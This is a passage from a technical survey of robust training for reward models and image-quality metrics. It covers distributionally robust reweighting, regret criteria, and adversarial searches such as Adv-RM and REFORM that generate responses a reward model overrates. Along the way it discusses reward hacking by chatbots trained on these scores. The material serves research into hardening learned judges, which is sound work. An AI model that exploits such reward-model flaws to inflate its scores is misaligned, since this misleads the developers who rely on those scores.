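The reward models were based on Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B and trained on 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection. They were then tested on RewardBench, a separate benchmark, for how often they scored the better of two responses higher. The table gives the average over four categories (chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning), with standard errors where the paper reports them.

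| Radius $\rho$ | Gemma, mean of five runs | Gemma, single run | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 72.3 ± 0.4 | 71.7 | 79.3 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 ± 0.1 | 72.7 | 77.6 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 ± 0.5 | 73.3 | 78.8 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 ± 4.0 | 74.6 | 69.1 |
| 0.6 | 56.2 ± 4.6 | 71.8 | 66.8 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 ± 5.3 | 73.3 | 63.2 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 ± 8.7 | 73.4 | 66.4 |

In the five-run average, accuracy peaks at $\rho = 0.2$ with a gain of 0.6 points, about the size of its own standard error. At $\rho = 0.4$ there is a loss of 11.3 points. Mistral never beats its ordinary version. The separate single run of Gemma shows no such drop, which may reflect variation between runs. At $\rho = 1.0$, the standard error of 8.7 over five runs implies a standard deviation of about 19 points, so a few runs may succeed while others fail badly. Large radii seem to lower average accuracy and make training unreliable.

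Disagreement among raters may explain the collapse. If one recorded choice in five goes against the majority, 97% of batches of 16 contain at least one such choice. As the judge learns what most people prefer, these become its hardest comparisons, and a strong adversary puts nearly all the training weight on them. This would also fit the average of 46.4% at $\rho = 1.0$, which is worse than guessing.

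Changing the distance measure did not remove the problem. With chi-squared divergence, which penalises the squared changes in weight, and with one source of training data left out, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 73.0 to 74.5 at $\rho = 0.2$ and fell to 67.5 at 0.3 and 56.5 at 0.4. (The two measures use different units, so these radii do not correspond to the ones in the table.)

The improvement at small radii is concentrated in reasoning, where the five-run average rose from 66.8 to 71.4 at $\rho = 0.2$. In the single run, most of the rise in reasoning came from one mathematics subset, where accuracy rose from 47.7 to 61.7. The six programming subsets changed by at most 5 points. The paper says it is not clear why robust training should help with reasoning.

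Two other datasets test more directly for a shift away from Unified-Feedback. Ordinary training scored 83.3 on HHH Alignment, which tests for helpful, honest and harmless answers, and 72.7 on MT-Bench. The scores were 83.3 and 73.6 with $\rho = 0.1$, and 82.4 and 72.9 with $\rho = 0.2$. When the researchers removed Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons from the training data, every model trained with the total variation limit scored 0.9 to 6.8 points below the ordinary one on MT-Bench, while results on HHH Alignment were mixed. With chi-squared divergence, the model trained at $\rho = 0.2$ beat its ordinary counterpart on MT-Bench by 0.8 points, but the models trained at the other five radii did worse.

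Robust DPO produced larger gains in the same paper, and its best radius was also larger. On MT-Bench, the Gemma model's accuracy rose from 61.1 to 64.4 at $\rho = 0.4$. On HHH Alignment, it reached 70.6 at $\rho = 0.8$, compared with 69.2 for ordinary DPO, but dropped to 64.5 at $\rho = 1.0$. Accuracy on Unified-Feedback's own test set also rose, from 60.9 to 64.5 at the largest radius. Protecting against a shift normally lowers accuracy somewhat on familiar data, so the reweighting probably helped the chatbot learn from difficult comparisons in general.

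### Doubting the reward model instead of the data

Reweighting a dataset cannot add opinions that nobody recorded. One alternative is to let the adversary choose among reward models. Fisch and colleagues train a chatbot against a whole class of target reward models. Such a class could include a reward model for doctors even if no doctor had rated the training pairs, but somebody would have to put it there. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* describes this work as the closest to its own but objects that it is unclear how to choose the class.

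*Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) avoids choosing a list by allowing each response's reward to lie anywhere within $\kappa$ of its estimate. The worst case is then the estimate minus $\kappa$, and the solution multiplies each response's probability by $e^{-\kappa/\beta}$ before rescaling, a factor of 0.14 when $\beta = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.2$. Responses that appear in few comparisons get a larger $\kappa$, so the chatbot becomes less likely to produce them. In a small language-model test, a related reweighting left preference accuracy at 0.58.

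These methods protect the chatbot from a judge's mistakes but leave the judge as it was. Reweighting the training comparisons changes the judge itself.

### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

Minimising the worst-case loss can make a chatbot or a judge too cautious, because some situations are bad whatever it does. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) proposes minimising the worst-case regret instead. Regret is the difference between the reward a chatbot earns and the reward it could have earned if it had been optimised for the true reward function.

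Suppose a reward model gives three responses scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the adversary may change the scores by a total of 2. The chatbot must choose how often to give each response. The figures below come from applying the paper's formulas to this case.

| How often the chatbot gives each response | Expected score | Worst-case score | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% / 0% (trusts the reward model) | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
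| 50% / 50% / 0% (best worst-case score) | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 75% / 25% / 0% (best worst-case regret) | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The chatbot gets the best worst-case score by splitting its choices evenly between the top two responses, which limits how much the adversary can reduce that score by lowering either one. But if the first response is really worth 4, that chatbot scores only 2.5, which is 1.5 less than it could have. The regret criterion penalizes this shortfall, so it keeps more weight on the response that the reward model ranks first.

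Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks all the responses correctly, the regret method earns at least as much true reward as the worst-case method. With a correct ranking, however, always giving the top response would earn the most true reward, so no hedge would be necessary. The theorem also doesn't cover a preference shift that reverses the ranking, such as the earlier one from crowd workers to doctors.

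The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on the scores of one reward model and tested it with a larger one, which they call the gold model. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of pairs. Over five runs, the regret method's peak improvement in gold score was 1.43, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard training algorithms (GRPO and PPO) and 0.79 for the worst-case method. A simpler version of the regret method reached only 1.17. The full version's lead therefore depends on spreading the correction over several responses and giving the adversary a larger budget as the chatbot moves away from its starting point.

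The worst-case method's low score shows that its adversary was too strong, but the method might have scored higher with a weaker one. With a budget of zero, it reduces to ordinary training. The gold model is also not a human, and it had some influence on the result. Wang and colleagues used a stronger reward model to calibrate the starting budget and tune other settings, but never to update the chatbot.

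A judge's regret is its cross-entropy minus the lowest cross-entropy that any prediction could achieve, and this difference is the KL divergence. The rating adversary of Chen and colleagues maximises KL divergence, so it maximises regret. The reweighting adversaries in this section maximise cross-entropy instead, so they can put more weight on disagreement that no judge could remove, which pulls the judge's predictions towards an even split.

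### The cost in data

Robust training may also need more data. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the parameters learned by their robust methods shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, while the proven rate for ordinary DPO is $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the error bound therefore takes 16 times as much data for the robust methods and 4 times as much for ordinary DPO. Both results assume a simplified chatbot whose log-probabilities depend linearly on known features, up to normalisation.

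These are upper bounds, so the robust methods may learn faster than the proof guarantees. Sahu and Wells also found a gap in the proof, which applies a bound for parameters fixed in advance to parameters that depend on the data. They close the gap for their own method, which fits differences in reward by regression, and prove a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ for its Wasserstein and KL versions. They say in their introduction that the same technique gives this rate for the methods of Xu and colleagues, but later make this conditional on properties of the DPO loss that still need checking.

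The constants can matter more than the exponent. The KL bound of Xu and colleagues contains the factor $e^{L/\lambda}$, where $L$ is the largest possible loss and $\lambda$ is the lowest temperature the analysis allows. With $L = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, this factor multiplies the number of comparisons the bound requires by about 22,000.

All these rates measure the distance to the best robust parameters for the chosen radius, not to the parameters that would best predict the next group of raters. More data from the original raters reduces the first distance but does not necessarily reduce the second.

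## Perturbing the texts and images being judged

When the adversary changes the text or image itself, the judge still trains on the original rating. This assumes that people would give the changed version the same rating.

With text, a one-word edit can change how a person should judge the answer, and training on such an edit can be harmful. Suppose raters approve of an answer that correctly states, "These two medicines are safe to take together." If the perturbation set contains the version with "not" before "safe", training pushes the judge to score both versions alike, so it learns to ignore a word that reverses the answer's meaning.

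The assumption is usually less wrong for images. Faint noise rarely changes what a picture shows, but viewers who notice it will think the picture looks worse.

Text is harder to perturb than an image because words cannot change by small amounts. Some researchers therefore perturb word embeddings. Others do not limit themselves to small changes and generate whole responses that the reward model scores wrongly.

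### Small changes to word embeddings

Raters can't read a perturbed embedding, so nobody can check directly whether its rating should stay the same, but one can compare the radius with the distance between words of opposite meaning. In the film-review classifier that Miyato and colleagues trained without perturbations, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good", because the two words appear in similar sentences. Their cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between them) was 0.361. The rescaled embeddings have 256 numbers each and a typical length of 16, so the Euclidean distance between the two words is roughly $16\sqrt{2 \times 0.361} \approx 13.6$. A perturbation with a radius of 5.0, applied entirely to one word, would therefore cover only 37% of the distance from "good" to "bad".

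Adversarial training raised the cosine distance between "good" and "bad" to 0.463, and "bad" fell to 19th place among the neighbours of "good". Miyato and colleagues explain that the training prevents a small change from inverting the meaning of a sentence, which forces such words apart. This effect depends on a small radius, because the classifier would learn to treat the two words alike if the radius were large enough to swap them.

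These experiments measured generalisation to held-out texts rather than resistance to attacks. Adversarial training reduced the error on reviews of electronics from 6.24% to 5.61%, and on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of one-sentence film reviews, from 17.9% to 16.8%. The variant that needs no labels raised the Rotten Tomatoes error to 19.1%. The researchers had supplemented that dataset's roughly 9,600 labelled training sentences with millions of unlabelled ones. They suspect that the loss on the unlabelled text outweighed the rest of the training objective, so the classifier learned to withstand perturbations but classified less accurately.

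In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) apply embedding perturbations to reward models. The search for a perturbation starts at a random point within the radius, takes one gradient step and projects the result back within the radius. Training then minimises the sum of the losses on the original and perturbed comparisons.

They also train on edited text, with a weaker assumption about human ratings. The edits include typos, swapped words and unrelated sentences. If $y'$ is the edited version of a response $y$, training adds the penalty

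$$w \cdot \max\big(0,\; r(x,y') - r(x,y)\big)^2,$$

where $w$ sets its strength. If an edit raises the score from 1.0 to 1.4, the penalty is $0.16w$, and if the score falls, there is no penalty. The developer therefore only has to assume that the edit doesn't improve the response. This is much safer than assuming an unchanged rating, since people may well dislike an irrelevant sentence but will rarely prefer an answer because of it.

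Tamber and colleagues measured both robustness and performance on ordinary data. To test robustness, they ran a search that could edit a rejected response up to 512 times and succeeded if the response scored higher than the chosen one. They found that shorter searches can make a model look more robust than it is. Training on embedding perturbations gave little protection against inserted sentences, and combining methods protected better than any single method. They also report better accuracy and less reward hacking. The accuracy gain may partly reflect their choice of radius, since they kept only values that lowered the loss on held-out data.

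*RRPO* (2025) uses a similar one-step perturbation in its reward model for emotional speech. The perturbation changes a high-level representation of the speech instead of the sound, to target emotional expression rather than acoustic detail.

### Responses that a reward model overrates

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, place no limit on how far a response may differ from the training data. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write poor responses that the target reward model scores highly. Asking people to find such responses would be expensive, so they use a second reward model to estimate which are poor. In their simulated tests, the two reward models differ only in the order of their training data.

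Write $R_1$ for the target's score and $R_2$ for the second reward model's score, both scaled to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The attacking model learns by reinforcement learning to maximise

$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y),$$

provided that $R_1(x,y)$ exceeds the average target score of ordinary responses to the same prompt. A response below that threshold incurs a large penalty. The researchers tried values of $\lambda$ from 8 to 12, which makes the second score dominate. With $\lambda = 10$, a response that scores 1.0 and 0.8 earns $-7.0$, while one that scores 0.5 and $-1.5$ earns 15.5. The attacking model therefore looks mainly for responses that the second reward model rates very badly and the target still rates above average. Giving the two scores equal weight reduced the success rate in a simulated test from 92.9% to 16.4%, and removing the threshold reduced it to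 zero.

A filter then keeps only responses on which the two reward models disagree by at least 1.96 standard deviations more than usual. Each one becomes the rejected response in a new comparison with an ordinary response that scored above average. The researchers add about 1,000 of these comparisons to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again. The attack no longer works after two rounds of this process.

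Adv-RM doesn't assume that the rating stays unchanged, but it does assume that the generated response is worse than the ordinary one. This relies on the idea that disagreement between two reward models signals poor quality, which the researchers tested using a stronger reward model in place of human judgment. Among ordinary responses, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality (−0.05). Among the generated responses, where disagreement was much larger, the correlation was −0.70. Disagreement is therefore a useful sign of poor quality only when it is extreme.

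They also attacked three established reward models and asked four people to judge the results. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacking response higher and the evaluator thought it was worse. For comparison, the last column gives results for a method that replaces individual words with synonyms.

| Reward model attacked | Adv-RM, judged by people | Adv-RM, judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, judged by Llama 405B | Synonyms, judged by people |
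|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The responses had visible flaws of form or content, which differed between reward models. For two of the three reward models, human judges found that about a fifth of the attacks had failed. If a similar share of the training comparisons were mislabelled, they would train the reward model to reject acceptable responses. Llama 405B, in the second row, missed most of the flaws that people saw, which also shows the risk of checking labels with another learned judge.

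### What Adv-RM gained

The retrained reward models were versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Their accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. It improved from 61.2% to 64.0% on difficult chat and from 89.4% to 90.7% on reasoning, but fell from 97.2% to 96.1% on ordinary chat and barely changed on safety. The overall gain of 0.7 points is small, and RewardBench was not a fully independent test because Bukharin and colleagues also used it to choose when to stop training.

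The benefit of Adv-RM was clearer when the reward model's scores were used to train a chatbot. With Adv-RM, the chatbot kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many training steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the simulated setting, its best score was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that reward hacking began later. Other models, not people, scored the chatbots.

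Adv-RM did better on tests of robustness than on tests of generalisation. Its resistance to the repeated attack is limited evidence of robustness, because the same search procedure supplied the training examples. Adding many more than 1,000 examples made the chatbot worse. The researchers suspect that the examples are too alike and that the reward model overfits to them. The search also misses any bad response that both reward models overrate. The whole procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

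### Failures in both directions

A reward model can also underrate good responses. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) look for both kinds of error with a method called REFORM. To find good responses that the reward model underrates, they start with a chatbot trained on the recorded preferences. At each position, they take its five most likely next tokens and choose whichever gives the partial response the lowest reward, with an adjustment for fluency. (The printed formula has the wrong sign for this adjustment and would favour unlikely tokens.) To find bad responses that it overrates, they train a second chatbot on reversed preferences and choose tokens that raise the reward.

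The five-token limit works much like a radius. With ten or more tokens, the search found more overrated responses, but the text became less readable.

REFORM applies this search only to the 5% of training comparisons with the lowest loss, whereas the reweighting adversaries in the previous section concentrate on high-loss comparisons. In low-loss comparisons, the reward model already scores the preferred response well above the rejected one, so a variant that reverses this ranking is more likely to reveal a real mistake. Pathmanathan and Huang keep these variants, label them with the original preference and retrain the reward model from scratch.

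REFORM increased the training data for Anthropic HH, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, from 42,537 to 46,790 examples. The comparison method, RRM, used 340,296, eight times the original number, because it also pairs responses with random responses to other prompts. REFORM's smaller dataset reduces the compute needed for the final training, but these figures don't include the compute used to generate the new examples. The increase is almost exactly 10%, or two variants for every selected comparison. If the examples were counted after filtering, the filter removed nothing, which is hard to reconcile with the incomplete success the researchers report for overrated responses.

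Accuracy on unperturbed held-out comparisons fell slightly, from 63.28% to 62.69% on Anthropic HH and from 68.75% to 67.01% on PKU BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Each test set had 512 examples, so the drops amount to about three and nine comparisons and could be due to chance. Retraining from scratch was important, because when the researchers only fine-tuned the existing PKU reward model on the new examples, its accuracy dropped to 51.5%, close to guessing.

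To test robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang used a language model to change the length, capitalisation, repetition or spelling of the preferred response. On average, accuracy fell less with REFORM than with ordinary training or RRM, although REFORM did slightly worse on capitalisation. Chatbots trained with the new reward models did at least as well as those trained with the originals. On PKU, their responses were somewhat less harmful under both training algorithms, according to Gemini, another language model. Readability was similar, and changes in diversity were small and mixed. Pathmanathan and Huang measured both robustness and generalisation, but found a clear gain only in robustness.

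Unlike Adv-RM, REFORM depends on the unchanged-rating assumption in its robustness test, which suits some preferences better than others. A misspelled refusal of a dangerous request is still harmless, but a user who wanted help may prefer an answer without spelling mistakes. Adv-RM trains a reward model to give visibly flawed responses lower scores, while REFORM's underrated examples train it to overlook some of those flaws. Pathmanathan and Huang argue that training keeps a chatbot close to its starting point, so it won't learn to produce such flaws even if the reward model tolerates them. Their argument depends on how strong that constraint is, and it wouldn't apply to a judge that grades other people's chatbots.

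### Noise and image-quality metrics

A perturbation radius is easier to define for image-quality metrics than for other learned judges. A radius of 8/255, for example, means no pixel may change by more than 8 levels on the 0–255 brightness scale. Ordinary adversarial training uses the human score of the clean image as the target for the perturbed one.

The original picture's score is a poor training target for a noisy copy if people can see the noise. Suppose viewers gave a picture 7.0 out of 10 and would give the noisy version 6.6. Training an image-quality metric to output 7.0 for the noisy version teaches it to ignore damage it should detect. *Guardians of Image Quality* (2024), a benchmark of defences for image-quality metrics, notes that ordinary adversarial training may reduce their performance.

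One remedy, proposed in 2024, lowers the human score of each perturbed image during training. Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026) object in *BiRQA* that the correction must be recalculated for each dataset, because rating scales differ, and that it may rely on another quality metric, which the same noise could fool.

### Anchored training

BiRQA is an image-quality metric that compares a distorted image with the original. Its developers avoid assigning an exact score to perturbed images. In each training batch of 16 images, eight remain clean and serve as anchors, and the adversary perturbs the other eight. A perturbed image only has to stay between the two anchors whose human scores were just above and just below its own. If the metric predicts $\tilde{y}$ for the perturbed image and $\tilde{y}_{\text{above}}$ and $\tilde{y}_{\text{below}}$ for those anchors, the loss is

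$$\ell = \frac{1}{R}\max\big(0,\; \tilde{y} - \tilde{y}_{\text{above}},\; \tilde{y}_{\text{below}} - \tilde{y}\big),$$

where $R$ is the range of human scores in the batch. With anchors at 6.9 and 7.1, a prediction of 7.0 costs nothing, while a prediction of 7.3 is 0.2 too high. Training averages the four largest losses in the batch and gives this average the same weight as the ordinary prediction loss.

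Gushchin and colleagues prove a bound on the largest error $E$ in a batch. If the predictions for the anchors are within $a$ of their human scores, every perturbed image has an anchor within $g$ on each side, and no loss exceeds $\delta$, then

$$E \le a + g + R\delta.$$

In their example on a ten-point scale, $a = 0.1$, $g = 0.25$, $R = 10$ and $\delta = 0.01$, so no prediction is more than 0.45 from the clean image's score. The bound does not limit how far a prediction can be from the rating people would give the noisy image.

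Anchoring also leaves little room for human ratings to change. Each training batch covers only a twentieth of the rating scale, and eight anchors divide that range into seven gaps, so a gap is about 0.07 points wide on a ten-point scale. If noise lowered the human score from 7.0 to 6.6, a metric's correct prediction of 6.6 would be well below the lower anchor, and training would push it back up. The method therefore still depends on noise that people barely notice, as its developers acknowledge.

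They tested it on KADID-10k, a set of 10,125 distorted versions of 81 pictures. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and human scores on unperturbed images (radius zero) and on images perturbed at radius 8/255 by two attacks not used in training. The one-step attack is the method of Goodfellow and colleagues, and AutoAttack combines several stronger searches.

| Metric and training | Unperturbed | One-step attack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
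|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS, no adversary | 0.893 | 0.542 | 0.239 |
| LPIPS, adversary with original scores | 0.858 | 0.570 | 0.266 |
| LPIPS, adversary with adjusted scores | 0.852 | 0.730 | 0.481 |
| LPIPS, anchored | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.532 |
| BiRQA, no adversary | 0.954 | 0.568 | 0.350 |
| BiRQA, adversary with original scores | 0.902 | 0.571 | 0.357 |
| BiRQA, adversary with adjusted scores | 0.907 | 0.801 | 0.560 |
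| BiRQA, anchored | 0.941 | 0.832 | 0.597 |

Anchored training gave the best results under both attacks and lost the least accuracy on unperturbed images. Ordinary adversarial training hardly helped BiRQA, which is surprising because it used the same search and radius. The labels alone probably don't explain the difference, because lowering every score by a similar amount would barely change the ranking, and therefore the correlation. The method with adjusted scores also starts from an already trained metric and mixes clean images with perturbed ones, and anchored training does much the same. These steps may account for much of the gain.

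Gushchin and colleagues repeated the one-step attack at radii of 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 10/255. The correlations fell as the radius grew, but less so after anchored training. They call anchored BiRQA the best version at every radius, including zero, but their table shows that the version trained without an adversary is better on unperturbed images. A summary score across all four radii, where higher is better, was 0.563 for BiRQA with ordinary adversarial training, 0.769 with adjusted scores and 0.810 with anchors.

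Anchored training raised BiRQA's accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.6% to 58.0% on BAPPS, a dataset in which people chose which of two distorted images was closer to an original. It raised LPIPS's accuracy from 13.5% to 45.9%, which is still worse than guessing. Accuracy without an attack fell by 1.2 points for BiRQA and 0.6 points for LPIPS.

Anchored training made BiRQA much more robust to noise but did not improve its predictions on unfamiliar images. Gushchin and colleagues trained BiRQA on each of two datasets in turn and tested it on three others, without an attack. The anchored version had a slightly lower rank correlation in all six cases, by 0.003 to 0.012.

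The robustness tests themselves assume that perturbing an image doesn't change how people rate it, because they compare predictions for perturbed images with human scores for the clean ones. If the noise bothers viewers more in a clear sky than in a forest, a metric that correctly reflects this difference will correlate less with the clean-image scores. Asking people to rate a few hundred perturbed images at each radius would show how much this matters, and at what radius the original scores no longer suit the perturbed images.

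## Why the gains shrink as the perturbation grows

In several experiments, a weak adversary helped and a stronger one added little or did harm. When Chen and colleagues raised the radius for ratings from 0 to 0.25, each increase tended to help less than the one before. The reward model trained on reweighted comparisons gained 0.6 points at a radius of 0.2 and lost 11.3 at 0.4.

The gains may shrink for at least four reasons. The radius may have become as large as the error in the ratings. The search may stop before it reaches the edge of the perturbation set. The set may include changes that never happen in practice. The original rating may no longer be correct after the adversary changes the text or image. These explanations imply different results at larger radii, so a developer could tell them apart.

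### The radius catches up with the error

Suppose everyone who rated an item chose the first label, but only 90% of the population would choose it. A judge trained on the observed ratings moves towards 100%, where its KL divergence from the population is infinite. The exact worst-case solution for two labels gives a lower prediction, which falls further as the radius grows. (The figures in this subsection are calculations from that solution, not experimental results.)

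| Radius $\epsilon$ | Judge's prediction | KL divergence from the true 90/10 split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98.7% | 0.121 |
| 0.10 | 97.4% | 0.063 |
| 0.15 | 96.0% | 0.034 |
| 0.20 | 94.7% | 0.018 |
| 0.25 | 93.3% | 0.008 |
| 0.37 | 90.0% | 0.000 |
| 0.50 | 86.3% | 0.006 |
| 0.75 | 78.6% | 0.046 |

Each 0.05 increase in the radius, up to 0.25, lowers the prediction by about 1.3 points, but the divergence falls by less each time, by 0.058, then 0.029, 0.017 and 0.010. When the prediction is close to the true share, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the remaining error, so halving the error removes about three-quarters of the divergence. Beyond a radius of about 0.37, the judge's predictions become too cautious and the divergence rises again.

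The best radius for an item on which the raters are unanimous depends on how much of the population agrees with them. It is about 0.04 if 99% of people agree, 0.37 if 90% do, and 0.71 if 80% do. A real dataset mixes such items. For an even mix of items with 99% and 90% agreement, the average divergence is 0.060, 0.035, 0.025, 0.022 and 0.024 as the radius rises from 0.05 to 0.25 in steps of 0.05. The best single radius is about 0.2, which is too large for the items with 99% agreement and too small for those with 90%.

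If this is why the gains shrank, the divergence should keep falling for a while beyond a radius of 0.25 and then rise. It should start rising at a smaller radius when more people rate each item, because agreement among 25 raters is much better evidence of a real consensus than agreement among three. The curves did flatten sooner on MNLI, which has five raters per item, than on MT-Bench, where some items have only one, but the differences on MNLI are small enough to be noise.

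This explanation is also hard to apply to the published results. The search that Chen and colleagues printed leaves unanimous items unchanged, so their code would have to differ from it for the explanation to apply. When five raters split 80/20 or 60/40, the exact solution moves the prediction by less than three points at any radius they tried, so there is little error for a larger radius to correct.

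### The search runs out of steps

A larger radius has no effect if the search never reaches the edge of the set. In the earlier example, where the raters split 80/20 and the judge predicted 70/30, five steps covered a distance of 0.135. A sixth step would bring the distance to 0.18 and a seventh to 0.24, and the eighth would reach the limit of 0.25.

The search covers less distance as the judge improves. If the judge predicts 78/22 for the same item, five steps cover 0.029, which is less than the smallest non-zero radius in the sweep. All five radii would then have the same effect. This could also explain why the curves flatten most clearly on MNLI, where the trained Qwen judge had its lowest divergence.

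If the search takes too few steps to reach the edge of a larger radius, the gains would level off without reversing, and results at a radius of 0.5 or 1.0 would match those at 0.25, apart from noise. One way to test this is to record how far the search moves each item and count how many items reach the edge. Another is to keep the radius at 0.25 and raise the number of steps from five to ten. The extra steps will change nothing if the search already finds the worst case. If they do change the judge, it could get better or worse, since a stronger adversary might also make it too cautious.

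A poor search can have a more serious consequence in image classifiers, called catastrophic overfitting. A network trained against one large step can learn to resist that step while remaining vulnerable to a longer search. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, mostly used a single-step search, which works as well as a longer one when the radius is small. They switched to ten steps for the two largest radii in one comparison, 8/255 and 10/255. A sweep with a fixed number of steps may therefore compare a thorough adversary at small radii with a weak one at large radii.

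### Protection against changes that never happen

Even with a perfect search, a larger radius would not keep improving the judge. A larger set contains more rating patterns that will never occur in use, and training against them can make the judge less accurate on the patterns that do. Statistical theory covers this problem for Wasserstein distance, where the adversary moves the examples of a dataset. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explains that the method behaves like ordinary training if the radius is too small and gives an overly conservative solution if it is too large. The theory concerns how the right radius depends on the number of examples, $n$.

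An early answer was to make the set large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability. The worst-case loss is then an upper bound on the true loss. As Gao recounts, Esfahani and Kuhn showed that a radius proportional to $n^{-1/\max(2,d)}$ achieves this, where $n$ is the number of samples and $d$ is the number of dimensions in the data. With ten dimensions, halving this radius takes 1,024 times as much data. Word embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, so the radius would hardly shrink as data is added.

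However, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a survey, points out that the guarantee can hold even if the set of distributions doesn't contain the true one. Containing it is sufficient, but the worst-case loss over the set only has to exceed the true loss, and a much smaller set can achieve that. Gao proves that, under certain conditions, a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ is enough for $n$ samples, apart from logarithmic factors and an error of order $1/n$. Halving this radius takes only about four times as much data.

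In the Wasserstein method of Xu and colleagues, the worst-case loss is roughly the training loss plus $\rho\,V(\theta)$, where $\rho$ is the perturbation radius and $V(\theta)$ is the judge's sensitivity, or how sharply its loss changes when the data changes. Gao shows that the true loss exceeds the training loss by at most about $(\rho_0/\sqrt{n})\,V(\theta)$, where $\rho_0$ is a constant that depends on the problem. A radius of $\rho_0/\sqrt{n}$ is therefore enough to cover the sampling error, and a larger one penalises sensitivity more than sampling error justifies.

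For example, suppose one judge has a training loss of 0.50 and a sensitivity of 1, and another has a training loss of 0.52 and a sensitivity of 0.6. If sampling error justifies a radius of 0.03, the bounds on their true losses are 0.530 and 0.538, which favours the first judge. With a radius of 0.10, the worst-case losses are 0.60 and 0.58, so training would choose the second. Four times as much data would halve the justified radius to 0.015 and widen the first judge's advantage.

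So the theory predicts that performance peaks and then declines as the radius increases, and that the peak moves to a smaller radius as the dataset grows. Repeating a sweep on a random quarter of the comparisons would test this, since the best radius should be about twice as large. For an adversary that perturbs each item's ratings, the best radius depends on the number of raters per item, so the test would remove raters instead of items.

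This theory concerns new data from the same population. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) notes that most existing bounds require the radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows. These bounds also limit the worst-case loss over the whole set and do not directly describe performance under a particular shift.

*Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) says that if the distribution shifts, the set's radius must be large enough to include the shifted distribution. With a large dataset, a radius that covers a preference shift will be far larger than sampling error requires.

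Robust satisficing considers distributions at every distance from the data and allows the loss to increase with distance, so it doesn't require choosing a radius in advance. Under a shift, its error bound is the ordinary bound plus a multiple of the shift's size. But the paper finds performance comparable to the case without a shift only when the shift shrinks as the sample grows, and a preference shift does not shrink with sample size.

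### When a larger change makes the rating wrong

When the adversary changes the text or image, a large radius can also make the original rating wrong. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) give an example in which a single pixel determines an image's class. That pixel is 0 in one class and $\delta$ in the other, and every other pixel is 0. An ordinary classifier can separate the classes no matter how small $\delta$ is. But if the radius exceeds $\delta$, the adversary can turn an image of one class into an image of the other while the label stays the same. A classifier trained to ignore such changes can no longer use the only pixel that distinguishes the classes.

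Salman and colleagues tested how much this matters for real photographs by training networks on ImageNet at ten perturbation radii from 0 to 5. They then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its output for each of 12 other datasets. The test images contained no perturbations, so the experiment measured whether adversarial training had produced features useful for new tasks. The table gives the accuracy of one network, ResNet-50, on three of the datasets.

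| Radius | CIFAR-10 (broad categories) | Caltech-101 (objects) | Birdsnap (bird species) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.6 | 89.0 | 48.4 |
| 0.1 | 85.4 | 90.5 | 49.2 |
| 0.5 | 91.1 | 91.0 | 47.5 |
| 1 | 92.9 | 91.1 | 45.4 |
| 3 | 94.8 | 87.4 | 37.1 |
| 5 | 94.2 | 84.4 | 31.0 |

The radius here is the Euclidean length of the change to the whole image. A change of length 3, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, moves each colour value by only about 2 levels on the 0–255 scale. But the best radius is 30 times as large for CIFAR-10 as for Birdsnap.

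Salman and colleagues suggest that telling bird species apart depends on finer details, which a large perturbation can hide. To test this, they removed fine detail from the images in every dataset by shrinking them to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarging them again. Accuracy on Birdsnap then rose from 16.9% at a radius of 0.1 to 23.1% at a radius of 1, whereas it had fallen with the original images. This supports their explanation, although image resolution is only a rough measure of how much detail a task requires.

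Retraining the entire network on Birdsnap repaired much of the damage. At a radius of 5, the gap from ordinary training was 17.4 points with the network frozen, but only 2.3 points after retraining. Too large a radius may therefore do less harm if a developer can collect many ratings from the new raters, though that developer would also have less need for adversarial training.

The same reasoning suggests that a judge of tone could tolerate larger changes to a text than a judge of factual accuracy, where changing a single digit may matter. Once a perturbation is large enough to change people's ratings, the training labels would be wrong, so neither more data nor a better search would help. But this explanation can't account for Chen and colleagues' results, because their adversary leaves the items unchanged.

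### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

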